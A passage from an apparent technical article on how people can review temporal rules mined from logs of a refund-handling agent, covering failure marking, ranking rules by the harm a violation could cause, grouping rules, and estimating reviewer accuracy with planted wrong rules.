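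The sheet should mark the event at which the rule fails. Otherwise, the developer gets the answer "false", perhaps with a run, and has to study both the specification and the run to work out what went wrong, as Wickström (2025) describes in *Computer Says No*, a post about a testing tool for web applications. In V L R N, the sheet would mark R and add that no confirmation came before it. In V L C R, it would mark R and the end of the run.

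The exceptions need the most attention, because each one could be a violation, a legitimate special case or a labelling error. If the customer in run 8 wrote "sounds good" and the labeller missed it, run 8 is not an exception. If an employee had approved the refund in run 9 because of a billing error, the rule should be changed to allow such cases. The sheet should link to the original messages so that reviewers can check.

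For the same reason, it matters where the labels came from. A reviewer who sees only that run 7 was "good" might conclude that the company tolerates refunds without an identity check. If the source of the label is listed as "customer complaints", the reviewer can tell that nobody judged the procedure.

Staats and colleagues also suggest that tools should explain why they inferred each condition and point out gaps in the recorded runs. Kaufman and Murali's result gives reason to doubt that general explanations will help much. Pointing out a specific gap, such as "no run contains a customer who hesitated", may be more useful because it gives the reviewer a particular case to consider.

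### When there are hundreds of rules

The students in the Korean experiments had only 24 to 42 seconds for each invariant. A reviewer who looks at the exceptions and the nearest violating run needs much longer. At two minutes per rule, 300 rules take ten hours, and few reviewers will read the last hundred as carefully as the first hundred.

Ranking the rules lets reviewers start with the most important ones, but confidence is a poor basis for the ranking. Of the 40 candidates from the refund log, nine have a confidence of 1.00, and the company intends none of them. The identity rule comes 12th and the confirmation rule 17th, so a reviewer who stopped after ten rules would see neither.

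It is better to rank rules by the harm a violation could cause. The company can first list the actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying a refund, and then review the rules about what must come before them. For the refund log, this leaves four candidates, and the two intended rules rank second and third by confidence. A log with 42 event names has 41 such candidates for each risky action, which is few enough to read them all, including those the agent often breaks.

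Grouping rules saves further work. In four of the 12 rules above the 0.85 threshold, a note comes after some other event. One decision could cover all four, because they hold simply because every run ends with a note. In three others, the identity check comes before a lookup, a refund or a note. These should stay separate, because the company requires the check before a refund but not before a lookup.

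An automatic filter, such as VEPA's evidence threshold, can remove rules with little evidence before anyone reads them, but it won't remove a well-supported rule that only describes a habit. A language model could also review the rules before people do. Alamdari and colleagues found that models judging temporal rules became less accurate as the number of constraints grew, so the model should receive the rules one at a time. It would also need the company's requirements, including the unwritten ones.

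A second reviewer catches some mistakes but also rejects some intended rules. Suppose both reviewers must approve a rule, each is as accurate as Kaufman and Murali's programmers, and their errors are independent. They would then approve 26% of the unintended rules instead of 51%, and 55% of the intended ones instead of 74%. In practice their errors would overlap, because some conditions mislead almost everyone.

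The company can measure its reviewers' accuracy by mixing in rules it knows to be wrong, such as ones that contradict the written policy. If a reviewer approves 8 of 20 planted rules, the estimated error rate is 40%, and at that rate about 80 of 200 unintended rules would pass. With only 20 planted rules the estimate is rough, and the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Even at 19%, about 38 unintended rules would pass.
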